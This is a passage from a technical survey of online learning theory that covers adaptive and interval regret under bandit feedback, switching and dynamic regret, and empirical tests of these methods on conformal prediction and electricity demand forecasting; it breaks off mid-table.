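So far the forecaster has seen the losses of all the experts after each round. In many applications it sees only the loss of the option it chose. A website that shows a visitor one advertisement does not learn whether the visitor would have clicked on another. Researchers call this bandit feedback and refer to the experts as actions or arms.

Bandit feedback increases static regret only modestly. EXP3, a version of Hedge, draws an action at random and estimates its loss as the observed loss divided by the probability of choosing it. It estimates the loss of every other action as zero. These estimates are correct on average, and the regret is of order $\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, about $\sqrt K$ times that of Hedge.

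With bandit feedback, however, strong adaptivity is impossible. Daniely and colleagues prove that for every $\epsilon>0$, no bandit algorithm has regret of order $|I|^{1-\epsilon}$ on all intervals, even if we allow extra factors of $\ln T$. The proof needs only two actions and starts from an algorithm that guarantees a regret of at most $R$ over the game.

1. Let action 1 always have loss ½ and action 2 always have loss 1. Each choice of action 2 adds ½ to the regret, so the algorithm chooses it at most $2R$ times on average.
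2. Divide the game into $4R$ blocks of $T/(4R)$ rounds. In some block, the algorithm chooses action 2 at most half a time on average, so with probability at least ½ it never does.
3. Change the loss of action 2 to 0 in that block. An algorithm that doesn't choose action 2 there sees exactly the same losses as before and keeps choosing action 1.

The algorithm's regret in the block is therefore half the block's length with probability at least ½, and its expected regret is at least a quarter of the length. For a million rounds and $R=1{,}000$, some block of 250 rounds has an expected regret of at least 62.5. If $R$ is of order $\sqrt T$, the block's length grows like $\sqrt T$, and the regret remains proportional to that length.

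The derivation for full feedback has the same structure, because the guarantee for the whole game also limits how much weight the forecaster can give to an expert that looks bad. But with full feedback, observing a bad expert adds no regret; only acting on weak evidence does. A small increase in regret, by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln T}$, is therefore enough for a guarantee on every interval. With bandit feedback, the forecaster has to choose the bad action to observe it.

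The impossibility proof does not rule out a weaker form of adaptivity, in which the regret bound on every interval $I$ depends on $T$ instead of $|I|$. *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (Nguyen and Mehta, 2024) gives such a bound, of order $\sqrt{TK\ln(KT)}$, using a virtual sleeping expert for each action and interval. Fixed Share already gave a bound of this order.

### One more observation per round

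The impossibility proof no longer works if the forecaster can observe action 2 without playing it. In *Adaptive Regret for Bandits Made Possible*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study a forecaster that, in each round, plays one action and picks another to observe before it sees any loss. It incurs only the loss of the action it played. Tuning a machine learning system is an example, if each observation means training a model with different settings.

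Their algorithm, StABL, runs copies of EXP3 on geometric covering intervals and weights them much as SAOL does. All the copies learn from the same additional observation, so it must be useful to every copy at once. Dividing the observed loss by the probability of observing that action keeps the estimates correct on average, but they vary widely if a copy assigns high probability to an action that the forecaster rarely observes. Observing actions uniformly at random would prevent this but would increase the regret by a factor of about $\sqrt K$.

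StABL instead draws the observed action from a mixture of two distributions. Half of the probability follows the average of the copies' own distributions, so an action that any copy favours has a reasonable chance of observation. The other half is proportional to the square of the largest probability that any copy gives to the action, which controls the fluctuations in the meta-algorithm. The expected regret on every interval is of order

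$$\sqrt{K|I|\ln K}\;(\ln T)^{1.5}.$$

| Losses observed per round | Regret on every interval, up to constants |
|---|---|
| 1 | no bound of order $\lvert I\rvert^{1-\epsilon}$ is possible |
| 2 | $\sqrt{K\lvert I\rvert\ln K}\,(\ln T)^{1.5}$ |
| about $(\ln\ln T)/\epsilon$ | $\lvert I\rvert^{1/2+\epsilon}\sqrt{K\ln T}$ |
| about $\ln T$ | $\sqrt{K\lvert I\rvert}$ times a power of $\ln T$ |

The last two rows come from earlier methods in which each running copy observes the loss of its own choice. The second observation is enough to restore the dependence on $|I|$, but the logarithmic factors are large. For 16 actions and a million rounds, even with a leading constant of 1 and natural logarithms, the two-observation bound is about $342\sqrt{|I|}$, so it is informative only for intervals longer than about 117,000 rounds.

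For continuous decisions with convex losses, Lu and colleagues need three observations per round, two of which they use to estimate a gradient.

### Actions that are not always available

With full feedback, sleeping experts lead to strong adaptivity because the regret to an expert grows with the square root of the number of rounds in which that expert was awake. Nguyen and Mehta ask whether the same is possible in sleeping bandits, where an adversary chooses the available actions in each round. If at most $A$ of the $K$ actions are available at a time, their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{TA\ln K}$ to every action, counted over the rounds in which that action was available. The best earlier bound was $K$ times larger. The lower bound is of order $\sqrt{TA}$, and it is not known whether the extra $\sqrt{\ln K}$ factor is necessary.

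The bound contains $T$ even for an action that was available only briefly. Nguyen and Mehta prove that this is unavoidable for any algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{TA}$ to all actions. In their construction, one action is always available, and each of the others is available only in its own block of rounds. To have low regret to the permanent action, the algorithm must leave most of the temporary actions untried, and one of them may be the better choice in its block. The algorithm's regret to some temporary action is then proportional to the number of rounds in which that action was available, which is of order $\sqrt T$.

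The construction needs a new action for each block, so the number of actions $K$ must grow like $\sqrt T$. It therefore does not rule out algorithms whose regret grows quickly with $K$, such as one with a bound of order $K\sqrt T$.

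## Does low regret on every interval imply tracking a changing best expert?

Interval regret compares the forecaster with one fixed expert per interval. A more direct test of tracking a changing best expert compares the forecaster's total loss over all $T$ rounds with that of a comparator that also changes. Low regret on every interval guarantees low regret against such a comparator when the forecaster chooses among a finite list of experts. For a forecaster that chooses points from a smooth region such as a disk, Wang and colleagues proved in September 2026 that the guarantee is weaker than researchers had believed.

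### Adding up the blocks

Divide the game into $m$ consecutive blocks and let the comparator follow one expert in each. Switching regret is the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best comparator of this kind. For any division into blocks $I_1,\dots,I_m$, the difference is the sum of the interval regrets on the blocks, so switching regret is the largest such sum:

$$\max_{I_1,\dots,I_m}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}R_{I_i}.$$

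If the regret on every interval is at most $c\sqrt{|I|}$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^m c\sqrt{|I_i|}\;\le\;c\sqrt{m\sum_{i=1}^m|I_i|}\;=\;c\sqrt{mT}.$$

For strongly adaptive forecasters such as CBCE with Hedge, $c$ is of order $\sqrt{\ln K+\ln T}$, so switching regret is of order $\sqrt{mT(\ln K+\ln T)}$. The forecaster does not need to know $m$ or when the changes occur. The bound is largest when the blocks have equal lengths. For ten blocks of 1,000 rounds, the square roots of the lengths add up to 316, compared with 185 for nine blocks of 100 rounds and one of 9,100.

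With 16 experts and 10,000 rounds split into ten blocks, $\sqrt{mT(\ln K+\ln T)}$ is about 1,095. The proved bounds for ten equal blocks are as follows.

| Forecaster | What it needs to know | Bound on switching regret |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge, restarted at each change | the times of the changes | 372 |
| Fixed Share, with both rates tuned | $T$ and the number of changes | 704 |
| Squint with merged weights | an upper limit on $T$ | 2,301 |

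The last bound amounts to an average excess loss of 0.23 per round. The total bound falls to 525 if the best expert in each block has no loss. RESET's guarantee for all divisions at once has no $\ln T$, but its constants make the bound here about 5,600.

Summing the interval bounds over the blocks gives a good tracking bound only if each bound depends on the interval's length. If the bound on every block is of order $\sqrt{T(\ln K+\ln T)}$, as it is for Follow the Leading History and untuned Fixed Share, the sum is $m\sqrt{T(\ln K+\ln T)}$, or 3,462 in the example. This is $\sqrt m$ times as large as the sum with length-dependent bounds.

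Bounds that improve on easy data can also be summed over blocks. *Achieving All with No Parameters* derives a switching regret of order $\sqrt{mL\ln(KT)}$ for AdaNormalHedge, where $L$ is the total loss of the best comparator, and of order $m\ln(KT)/\Delta$ if the losses in each block are random with a gap $\Delta$. Manfred Warmuth and Wouter Koolen asked in 2014 whether one algorithm could do nearly as well as possible on both kinds of data. An earlier answer required knowing the number of blocks, $L$ and the gap in advance.

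### Good tracking can hide a bad interval

Conversely, low switching regret does not imply low regret on every interval. Suppose a forecaster has the lowest possible switching regret, and we change its weights in 100 consecutive rounds out of 10,000 so that it follows one expert chosen in advance. If that expert is always wrong in those rounds and another is always right, the forecaster's regret on the interval is 100. Hedge restarted at the beginning of the interval would have regret of at most 12.

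The change adds at most 100 to the total regret against any comparator. Since $\sqrt T$ is also 100, the whole-game guarantee keeps the same order of growth.

Gains in other rounds can hide poor performance on one interval, as under RESET's guarantee. Aggarwal (2026) notes in *Parameter-Free Interval-Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* that regret from earlier rounds may compensate for a short period of poor tracking.

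### Comparators that move gradually

A comparator need not jump from one expert to another. Dynamic regret allows it to use any weights $u_{t,1},\dots,u_{t,K}$ in each round:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(h_t-\sum_{k}u_{t,k}\,\ell_{t,k}\Big).$$

No forecaster can keep this small against every comparator, because a comparator that follows the best expert of each round may have no loss even on data that nobody can predict. Useful bounds therefore grow with how much the comparator moves. For experts, let $S$ be the total weight that the comparator moves from one expert to another during the game. A comparator that switches between experts $m-1$ times has $S=m-1$.

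*Achieving All with No Parameters* proves that any algorithm with regret of at most $c\sqrt{|I|}$ to every expert on every interval has dynamic regret of at most

$$c\sqrt{(1+S)\,T}.$$

The proof cuts the comparator's weights into horizontal layers, each constant on one interval. Suppose a comparator gives expert A the weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 over four rounds, and gives expert B the remaining weight. The weights on A split as follows.

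| Layer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rounds 2–4 | | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Round 2 | | 0.2 | | |
| Round 4 | | | | 0.3 |
| Weight on A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A's layers have a total thickness of 0.8, which is the sum of the increases in A's weight, counting the first 0.2 as an increase from zero. No other way of cutting gives a smaller total. B's layers have a total thickness of 1.0. Between rounds, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 of the weight moves from one expert to the other, so $S=0.8$ and the combined thickness of 1.8 equals $1+S$.

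The dynamic regret is the sum over layers of the layer's thickness $a_j$ times the forecaster's regret to that expert on the layer's interval $U_j$. Applying the interval bound to each layer gives

$$\sum_j a_j\,c\sqrt{|U_j|}\;\le\;c\sqrt{\sum_j a_j}\,\sqrt{\sum_j a_j|U_j|}\;=\;c\sqrt{1+S}\,\sqrt{T}.$$

The last sum is $T$ because the layers present in any round have a total thickness of 1.

A comparator that shifts its weight steadily from A to B over 10,000 rounds changes in every round, so cutting the game at every change would give 10,000 blocks and a useless bound. The layers give $c\sqrt{2T}$, the same as for a single sudden switch. This makes sense because the gradual shift is an average of sudden switches at different times, and a forecaster that does well against each of them does well against their average.

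### What researchers believed about convex losses

When the forecaster plays a point $x_t$ in a convex region and has a convex loss $f_t(x_t)$, the comparator is a sequence of points $u_1,\dots,u_T$ in the same region. Its path length is the total distance it travels,

$$P=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\lVert u_t-u_{t-1}\rVert.$$

Martin Zinkevich introduced dynamic regret in 2003 and proved that it is of order $(1+P)\sqrt T$ for gradient descent. The best possible order is $\sqrt{(1+P)T}$. *A Closer Look at Temporal Variability in Dynamic Online Learning* (Campolongo and Orabona, 2021) reviews these results and repeats, in general terms, the claim that strongly adaptive regret bounds imply dynamic ones. Elad Hazan's 2022 textbook on online convex optimisation calls interval regret the more general measure for the same reason.

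The claim goes back to 2017 work by Zhang and colleagues, who proved a narrower result. Their comparator is the minimiser of each round's loss, and their bound depends on how much the loss functions change, not on path length. For convex losses the bound is of order $T^{2/3}F^{1/3}$, up to logarithms, where $F$ is the sum of the largest changes in the loss function from each round to the next. If two experts alternate as the best, $F$ is about $T$ and the bound is useless, although a fixed comparator would be easy to match.

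Zhang, Lu and Yang (2020), in *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously*, tried to extend the argument to arbitrary comparators. They cut the game into pieces of length $n$ and replaced the moving comparator with a fixed point on each. If the losses change by at most one unit per unit of distance, this adds at most $nP$ to the comparator's loss. The interval regrets add up to about $T/\sqrt n$. The best $n$ gives a bound of about $P^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For $P=10$ and a million rounds, this is about 21,500, compared with 3,200 for $\sqrt{PT}$. They left open whether a better argument could close the gap.

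### A counterexample on a disk

Wang and colleagues proved that this gap cannot be closed in general. On a Euclidean ball, decisions can have regret of at most $\sqrt{|I|}$ on every interval and still have dynamic regret of order $P^{2/5}T^{3/5}$. For $P=10$ and a million rounds, that is 10,000, ignoring constants.

Their construction uses two points close together on the edge of the unit disk. With these values of $P$ and $T$, the points are $u_+=(0.1,\,0.995)$ and $u_-=(-0.1,\,0.995)$. The loss alternates between

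$$f_+(x)=1-u_+\!\cdot x\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_-(x)=1-u_-\!\cdot x,$$

staying the same for 20,000 rounds at a time. Each loss is zero at its own point and positive everywhere else on the disk. The comparator moves to the right point at every change, so it has no loss. It makes 49 moves of length 0.2, for a path length of 9.8.

For these losses, a forecaster that plays the top of the disk, $(0,1)$, in every round loses 0.005 per round and satisfies all the interval bounds. Within one block of 20,000 rounds, the best fixed point has no loss, so the regret is 100, below the permitted $\sqrt{20{,}000}\approx141$. Over longer intervals, the best fixed point has to suit both losses, and on two complete blocks the top of the disk is the best choice, so the regret is zero. But over the whole game the forecaster loses about 5,000, while the changing comparator loses nothing.

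A forecaster that never moves has no guarantee on other data. To get one, we can play $(0,1)$ as long as the losses follow this sequence, and start CBCE in the first round in which they don't. Every interval then splits into at most two parts, each with a good regret bound. This algorithm is artificial. The theorem shows that the interval guarantee alone is not enough to prove that CBCE tracks well, but it does not show that CBCE itself would track badly on a disk.

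The ratio between $P^{2/5}T^{3/5}$ and $\sqrt{PT}$ is $(T/P)^{1/10}$, which grows slowly. It is about 3 in the example and reaches 10 only when $T/P$ is $10^{10}$. Curved losses have a similar gap. On a different rounded region, Wang and colleagues construct quadratic losses and decisions with regret of at most 1 on every interval and dynamic regret of order $P^{3/5}T^{2/5}$, where the optimal order is $P^{2/3}T^{1/3}$. In the example, these two expressions equal 1,000 and about 464.

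### Why corners matter

The proof for experts can split the comparator into layers because every weight vector is an average of single experts, which are the corners of the set of weight vectors. If the comparator moves slowly, its weights on the corners also change slowly, and an interval bound applies to each corner because it is a fixed point. With linear losses, replacing the comparator with layers of corners adds no error. The same argument applies to any region with finitely many corners, though the constant in the bound may be larger.

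On a disk, every point of the edge is the unique best choice for some linear loss, so no fixed point is best for two losses whose best points differ, however close those points are. If they are $2\delta$ apart, any fixed point is worse than the best point by at least about $\delta^2/2$ on one of the two losses. The best fixed point on an interval that includes many moves of the comparator is therefore worse than the comparator by about this much per round, while the regret on short intervals adds up to too much.

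Wang and colleagues make this exact for linear losses. They consider points within a distance $r$ of each other, each the best choice for some loss, and measure how much worse a single replacement point must be on the worst of those losses. This gap is of order $r^2$ for a ball, but it is zero for small enough $r$ when the region has finitely many corners. They prove that, in a fixed region, low regret on every interval ensures dynamic regret of the optimal order exactly when the region has finitely many corners.

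Polygons with many sides lie in between. The bound for a regular polygon with $N$ sides multiplies the path length $P$ by a factor of order $N$. For 100 sides the factor is about 16, so for $P=10$ and a million rounds the bound is about four times $\sqrt{PT}$.

Better use of the interval bounds can't avoid the problem. Any proof that starts from them gives each interval a non-negative weight, so that the weights of the intervals containing each round sum to 1, and then adds up the weighted bounds. Wang and colleagues use linear programming duality to show that the best bound from such a proof equals the largest dynamic regret that the interval guarantees allow.

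### Learning on a larger ball

An algorithm can have low regret on every interval and also track a changing comparator if it does more than the interval guarantee requires. Zhang, Lu and Yang's first method runs copies of gradient descent on covering intervals and combines them with AdaNormalHedge, starting each new copy where the previous copy of the same length stopped. Copies of the same length also share a step size, so together they form one uninterrupted run of gradient descent, which can follow a moving comparator. The dynamic regret is of order $\sqrt{(1+P)T\ln T}$. Their second method also handles moving comparators on every interval.

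The repair by Wang and colleagues works with any algorithm that has good interval regret. In the counterexample, if we extend the two losses beyond the disk, the point $(0,\,1.005)$ has zero loss in every round, exactly like the moving comparator. A forecaster with low regret to that point over the whole game would also have low regret to the comparator. They therefore run the interval algorithm on a ball with twice the radius of one that contains the original region. In each round:

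1. The interval algorithm proposes a point $y_t$ in the larger ball.
2. The forecaster plays $x_t$, the nearest point to $y_t$ in the original region, and observes the gradient $g_t$ of the loss there.
3. If moving from $x_t$ towards $y_t$ would lower the loss, the forecaster removes from $g_t$ the part along that direction. Call the result $d_t$.
4. The interval algorithm receives the linear loss $d_t\cdot y$.

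The third step prevents the interval algorithm from gaining by proposing points the forecaster can't play. The true regret in the round is then at most $d_t\cdot(y_t-u)$ for every point $u$ in the original region, so bounding the regret on the larger ball is enough.

To do this, take an interval on which the comparator travels a distance $P_I$, and replace the comparator with its last point. Let $D_t$ be the sum of $d_1,\dots,d_t$ within the interval, and let $M$ be the greatest length of $D_t$ before the last round. Summation by parts shows that the replacement adds at most $MP_I$ to the comparator's loss. Split the interval after a round $s$ where $D_s$ has length $M$, and in the first part move the fixed point a distance $P_I$ in the direction opposite to $D_s$. This lowers the total loss by exactly $MP_I$, which offsets the increase.

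The shifted point may lie outside the original region, but it stays in the larger ball if $P_I$ is at most the radius of the smaller one. Cutting the game each time the comparator has moved that far gives on the order of $1+P$ intervals, each in two parts. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives dynamic regret of order $\sqrt{(1+P)T}$, up to logarithms. Adding a quadratic term to the loss in step 4 lets the method also reach the optimal order for curved losses. The larger ball makes the constants worse.

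Path length can also overstate how hard a comparator is to follow, since a point moving steadily in one direction is easier to predict than one that wanders. If the interval algorithm can compete with comparators that move in a straight line at constant speed, the same method has only logarithmic regret against such a comparator under squared loss, while the bound based on path length is of order $T^{1/3}$.

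### Discounted regret

Another way to emphasise recent performance is to give old losses less weight. For a discount factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the discounted regret to expert $k$ at round $T$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda^{T-t}\,(h_t-\ell_{t,k}).$$

Yang and colleagues show that the discounted regret is a weighted average of ordinary regrets on intervals that end at round $T$. With $\lambda=\frac12$ and three rounds, the weights on the rounds are ¼, ½ and 1. The discounted regret is then half the regret on the last round, plus a quarter of the regret on the last two rounds, plus a quarter of the regret on all three. In general, the regret on the last $n$ rounds has weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$ for $n<T$, and the regret on the whole game has weight $\lambda^{T-1}$.

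The average length of these intervals is at most $1/(1-\lambda)$. Since a bound of the form $c\sqrt n$ is concave in $n$, its average is at most its value at the average length, and the discounted regret is at most

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1-\lambda}}.$$

This holds for all discount factors at once, so the user doesn't have to choose one before the game. With $\lambda=0.999$, the average length is 1,000 rounds. With 16 experts, Squint with merged weights therefore has discounted regret of at most 236 at round 10,000, the same as its bound on the last 1,000 rounds. The shape of the region makes no difference, because the comparator stays fixed.

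### Experts who come back

Interval bounds are also limited when the same few experts keep returning. Suppose a comparator changes $m-1$ times but uses only $n$ different experts. A forecaster that kept track of earlier winners would have to find each good expert only once. Adding up interval bounds can't show the resulting reduction in regret, because each bound includes the regret from finding the block's best expert among all $K$.

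Yoav Freund posed this problem, and Olivier Bousquet and Manfred Warmuth solved it in 2002 for mix loss and other mixable losses. Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, divide the unavoidable regret into three parts:

$$\underbrace{n\ln\frac Kn}_{\text{find the few experts}}+\underbrace{m\ln n}_{\text{choose among them}}+\underbrace{m\ln\frac Tm}_{\text{locate the changes}}.$$

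These terms come from counting the possible comparators. Under mix loss, exponential weighting over a list of comparators has regret of at most the logarithm of their number. With 1,000 experts, 10,000 rounds and 100 blocks, that logarithm is 1,243 if the comparator can choose any expert in each block, and 566 if it uses only two experts across all blocks. The choice of when to switch contributes 552 in both cases, and the choice of experts contributes 691 in the first case and 14 in the second.

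Bousquet and Warmuth's algorithm achieves nearly this regret without listing the comparators. It mixes in the forecaster's weights from earlier rounds instead of redistributing weight equally as Fixed Share does, so an expert who did well long ago gains weight faster than one who never did. In 2021, Robinson and Herbster reduced the computation for such methods to order $K$ per round.

Assos and colleagues ask whether memory helps as much when the forecaster chooses points in $d$ dimensions. For general convex and strongly convex losses, it doesn't improve the order of growth, because existing methods already match the lower bounds even for comparators that return to a few points. For exp-concave losses, memory does improve it. Treating a fine grid of points as the experts gives regret of order $nd+m$, up to logarithms, but the grid can have exponentially many points. The efficient method,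 which adds up interval bounds, has regret of order $dm$. With $d=100$, two recurring points and 1,000 blocks, $nd+m$ is 1,200 and $dm$ is 100,000.

Assos and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can close this gap if a standard conjecture about random hypergraphs holds. A hypergraph is a network whose links can join several nodes at once, and the conjecture states that no fast algorithm can detect a hidden, fully linked group of nodes if the group is too small. They encode such a network as a sequence of losses. If the group exists, a comparator that alternates between two points does much better than one that stays at the origin, so a forecaster with low regret must also do much better. If the group does not exist, no forecaster can gain much over staying at the origin. The loss of a fast forecaster with low enough regret would therefore show whether the group exists. Under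 the conjecture, this rules out regret much below $m\sqrt d$ for fast algorithms, which is 10,000 in the example, a tenth of what the efficient method guarantees.

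## Do these methods help on real data?

Researchers have rarely run interval-covering methods on real data. In one large test on 5,111 time series, the covering method usually beat the other methods, although a single gradient learner came close. Most other real-data studies use Fixed Share or something like it, and in some of them Hedge, one fixed window or an equal split did better.

### Simulated changes

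Jun and colleagues tested CBCE on synthetic data, where they controlled when the best option changed. The first test has 1,000 experts and 900 rounds. Each expert's loss is the absolute value of a normal draw with standard deviation ½, capped at 1. One favoured expert's loss is then lowered by ½, but not below zero, and the favoured expert changes after rounds 300 and 600. The favoured expert's mean loss is about 0.08 and everyone else's is about 0.39, so in each stretch of 300 rounds, a forecaster that weights all experts equally has a total loss about 92 higher than the best expert's.

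The rivals were SAOL, AdaNormalHedge and Fixed Share, which received the true length of the game and the true number of changes. All but Fixed Share combined copies of a coin-betting forecaster, with one new copy per round. Jun and colleagues averaged 200 runs and plotted the loss as a 10-round moving average. They rank the curves but give neither the sizes of the gaps nor the recovery times:

- CBCE with the second gambler, the one that benefits when a copy's losses are close to the forecaster's, had the lowest loss overall.
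- CBCE with the Krichevsky–Trofimov gambler recovered sooner after each change but had a higher loss once it had settled.
- AdaNormalHedge lost to both versions of CBCE and beat SAOL.
- Fixed Share was the slowest to recover, but afterwards it was competitive with the best method.

The bounds are too loose to predict these results. Even with the exact covering constant, CBCE's meta-regret bound on rounds 301 to 600 is about 417, but regret over those 300 rounds can't exceed 300. CBCE and SAOL rank in the order suggested by the growth rates of their published bounds. AdaNormalHedge's bound grows at the same rate as CBCE's, so its lower rank must have another cause.

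Each new copy also inherited the forecaster's current weights instead of the equal weights that the usual proof assumes. This saves relearning when the best expert has not changed, but a copy may start with very little weight on the expert that becomes best next, and its static bound gets worse as that weight shrinks.

The second test is metric learning, in which an algorithm learns a distance measure from pairs of points labelled as being in the same cluster or different ones. The points have 25 coordinates, and the clustering behind the labels changes after rounds 500 and 1,000 of 1,500. The two versions of CBCE and AdaNormalHedge performed indistinguishably, and all three beat SAOL. Neither test includes methods that use a sliding window, discounting or periodic restarts.

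### Prediction intervals under drift

The large test on real data concerns prediction intervals. A model forecasts tomorrow's value, and a second algorithm chooses a radius so that the forecast plus or minus the radius contains the true value 90% of the time. Conformal prediction chooses the radius from the model's past errors, but its standard guarantee fails if the data drift. Online versions choose a radius $s$ and then incur a loss that depends on $S$, the smallest radius that would have covered the true value. The loss is $0.9\,(S-s)$ when $s$ is too small and $0.1\,(s-S)$ when it is too large. The fixed radius that minimizes the total loss is the 90% quantile of the values of $S$. A gradient step raises the radius by nine units after a miss and lowers it by one unit after a success.

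Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, applied CBCE to this problem under the name SAOCP. It starts a gradient learner in every round on the data-streaming schedule, so it does cover intervals. Its rivals were:

- SCP, which uses the 90% quantile of all past radii;
- NExCP, which computes the same quantile but discounts old observations exponentially;
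- FACI, which combines gradient learners with different step sizes, all running throughout, and uses them to choose a quantile of past errors;
- FACI-S, which is FACI applied to the radius directly;
- SF-OGD, a single gradient learner whose steps shrink as its past gradients accumulate.

The experiments used hourly, daily and weekly series from the M4 forecasting competition and daily banking series, scaled each series to $[0,1]$, and tested on its last 120 points. The next table gives averages over the 4,227 daily M4 series for two forecasting models, boosted decision trees and Prophet, which predicts a value from the date alone. The "worst error" is the largest gap between the miss rate and 10% over any 20 consecutive points.

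| Method | Coverage, trees | Width, trees | Worst error, trees | Coverage, Prophet | Worst error, Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCP | 76.9% | 0.184 | 0.466 | 59.9% | 0.614 |
| NExCP | 81.8% | 0.183 | 0.420 | 71.5% | 0.559 |
| FACI | 84.6% | 0.169 | 0.308 | 76.7% | 0.397 |
| SF-OGD | 87.3% | 0.173 | 0.246 | 86.2% | 0.220 |
| FACI-S | 87.5% | 0.169 | 0.240 | 86.6% | 0.210 |
| SAOCP | 86.9% | 0.162 | 0.213 | 86.7% | 0.172 |

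NExCP, which discounts old losses, did badly, but this may be mostly because it sets its radius to a quantile of past radii. It can never choose a radius larger than any it has seen, so it falls behind when a poor model's errors keep growing. FACI has a similar restriction. FACI-S removes it, and coverage with Prophet rises from 76.7% to 86.6%. The test can't separate the effect of the quantile from that of discounting, because no rival in it discounts old losses while choosing the radius directly.

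SAOCP's advantage over the single learner SF-OGD is smaller. On the hourly series with Prophet, SF-OGD had the lower worst error, 0.138 against 0.143. In six cases, covering the hourly and daily series with three forecasting models each, SF-OGD's overall coverage was closer to 90% in five. SAOCP's intervals were narrower in all six, partly because they covered slightly less.

Chance also limits how low the worst error can go. If misses were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, a standard approximation gives an average of four or five misses in the worst of the 101 overlapping windows, and a mean worst error between 0.13 and 0.14. The hourly results for SAOCP and SF-OGD with Prophet are at about this level, so the difference between them is little evidence that either method is better. The daily results leave more room for improvement, and SAOCP did better on them with all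 three models.

The guarantee is far too loose to explain any of this. Bhatnagar and colleagues prove that SAOCP's regret on any $k$ consecutive rounds is at most $15D\sqrt{k(\ln T+1)}$, where $D$ is the largest possible radius. For $k=20$ and $T=120$ this is $161D$, but the regret on 20 rounds can't exceed $18D$ anyway. The bound is informative only for intervals of about 2,450 rounds or more.

A second experiment used an image classifier to predict sets of labels. The images switched between clean and heavily corrupted versions every 500 rounds, or became gradually more corrupted. SAOCP and SF-OGD stayed closest to 90% coverage, especially just after a change. On one data set SAOCP had slightly better coverage than SF-OGD, and on the other it had similar coverage with smaller sets.

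*AdaptiveConformal* (2023), which describes a software package for these methods, explains that SAOCP's candidates share one learning rate and are active for a limited time, whereas FACI's have different learning rates and can always contribute. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) follows FACI's approach. It smooths the gradient step and combines eight such learners by exponential weighting with optional weight sharing. Jun and Ohn tested the method on 6,000 simulated rounds in which the noise level changed every 1,500 rounds. With heavy-tailed noise, cumulative coverage stayed closer to 90% than it did for the unsmoothed method, and the difference was smaller with normal noise. The interval guarantee requires tuning to one interval length, and Jun and Ohn leave strongly adaptive methods to future work.

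All these methods adjust the radius without changing the forecasting model, and *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) observes that most work in the area does the same. Changing the model can help more. *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) compares SAOCP and similar methods with one that updates the classifier without seeing the true labels. On images of gradually worsening quality, this method nearly matched their coverage with much smaller prediction sets.

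### Electricity demand

Electricity companies often have many forecasting models that are good in different seasons or at different hours. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) combines such models for the French supplier EDF. Some of these experts "sleep", meaning they make no forecasts at certain times, as winter heating models do in summer. The paper's combining methods use only weight sharing, not interval covering, and are compared with Hedge and an equal average of the experts.

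The Slovakian data have 35 experts and one forecast a day, for the hour before noon, over 1,095 days. The French data have 24 experts and 15,360 half-hourly values, and at noon each day the forecaster must predict the next 24 hours. In the gradient versions, each expert's loss is its prediction times the slope of the forecaster's loss, so the guarantee compares the forecaster with the best fixed mixture of experts instead of the best single expert. The table gives root mean square errors. The methods in the middle four rows tuned their parameters as they ran.

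| Forecaster | Slovakia (MW) | France (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of the awake experts | 31.1 | 0.724 |
| Best single expert, in hindsight | 30.4 | 0.782 |
| Best fixed mixture, in hindsight | 29.2 | 0.683 |
| Hedge | 31.1 | 0.724 |
| Hedge, gradient version | 28.2 | 0.640 |
| Fixed Share | 27.8 | 0.658 |
| Fixed Share, gradient version | 28.5 | 0.623 |
| Best sequence of experts with at most 50 changes, in hindsight | 23.1 | 0.534 |

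Sharing weight improved the plain version of Hedge on both data sets. With the gradient version, Fixed Share reduced the error on the French data by less than 3%, and Hedge had the lower error on the Slovakian data. Fixed Share would have had the lower error there with the best constant parameters, 27.2 against 28.2, but it has two parameters to tune, and tuning them online removed this advantage. Even the best online forecaster had a much higher error than the best sequence of experts, shown in the last row.

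The errors on the French data also depended on the time of day. Fixed Share was much more accurate than the best fixed mixture between 12:00 and 21:00, but slightly less accurate between 6:00 and 12:00, when the forecasts were oldest. Hedge was at least as accurate as that mixture in every half-hour. Devaine and colleagues suggest that an extra update around midnight would help Fixed Share.

The theoretical learning rates were far too small. For the gradient version of Hedge on the Slovakian data, the theoretical rate was about $2\times10^{-8}$, while the best constant rate was about $10^{-4}$, some 5,000 times larger. At the theoretical rates the weights hardly move, so the forecast stays close to an equal average of the experts. These rates are small because they protect against losses as large as the bound on the data allows, and real forecasting errors are much smaller.

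Fixed Share divides the weight it redistributes equally among the experts. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (Hu, 2026) replaces that rule with a learned one. After each round, a transformer neural network chooses the learning rate, the fraction of weight to share and which experts receive it. Its training uses the best switching sequences in hindsight. The paper compares the method with Hedge, Fixed Share and a hand-designed rule for unequal sharing, none of which use that information.

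On seven kinds of simulated data, with 32 experts and 600 rounds, Fixed Share's regret to a changing expert was 15% to 32% lower than Hedge's, and the learned rule lowered it by another 1% to 5%. Fixed Share's mean regret was at most 22 on each kind, below Hedge's bound of 32, which applies even when the best expert never changes. The gap between learned and equal sharing was larger on household electricity use, measured every ten minutes. The table gives the regret per round to the best sequence of experts with a given number of changes.

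| Changes allowed | Hedge | Fixed Share | Unequal sharing, by hand | Unequal sharing, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0176 | 0.0168 | 0.0081 | 0.0063 |
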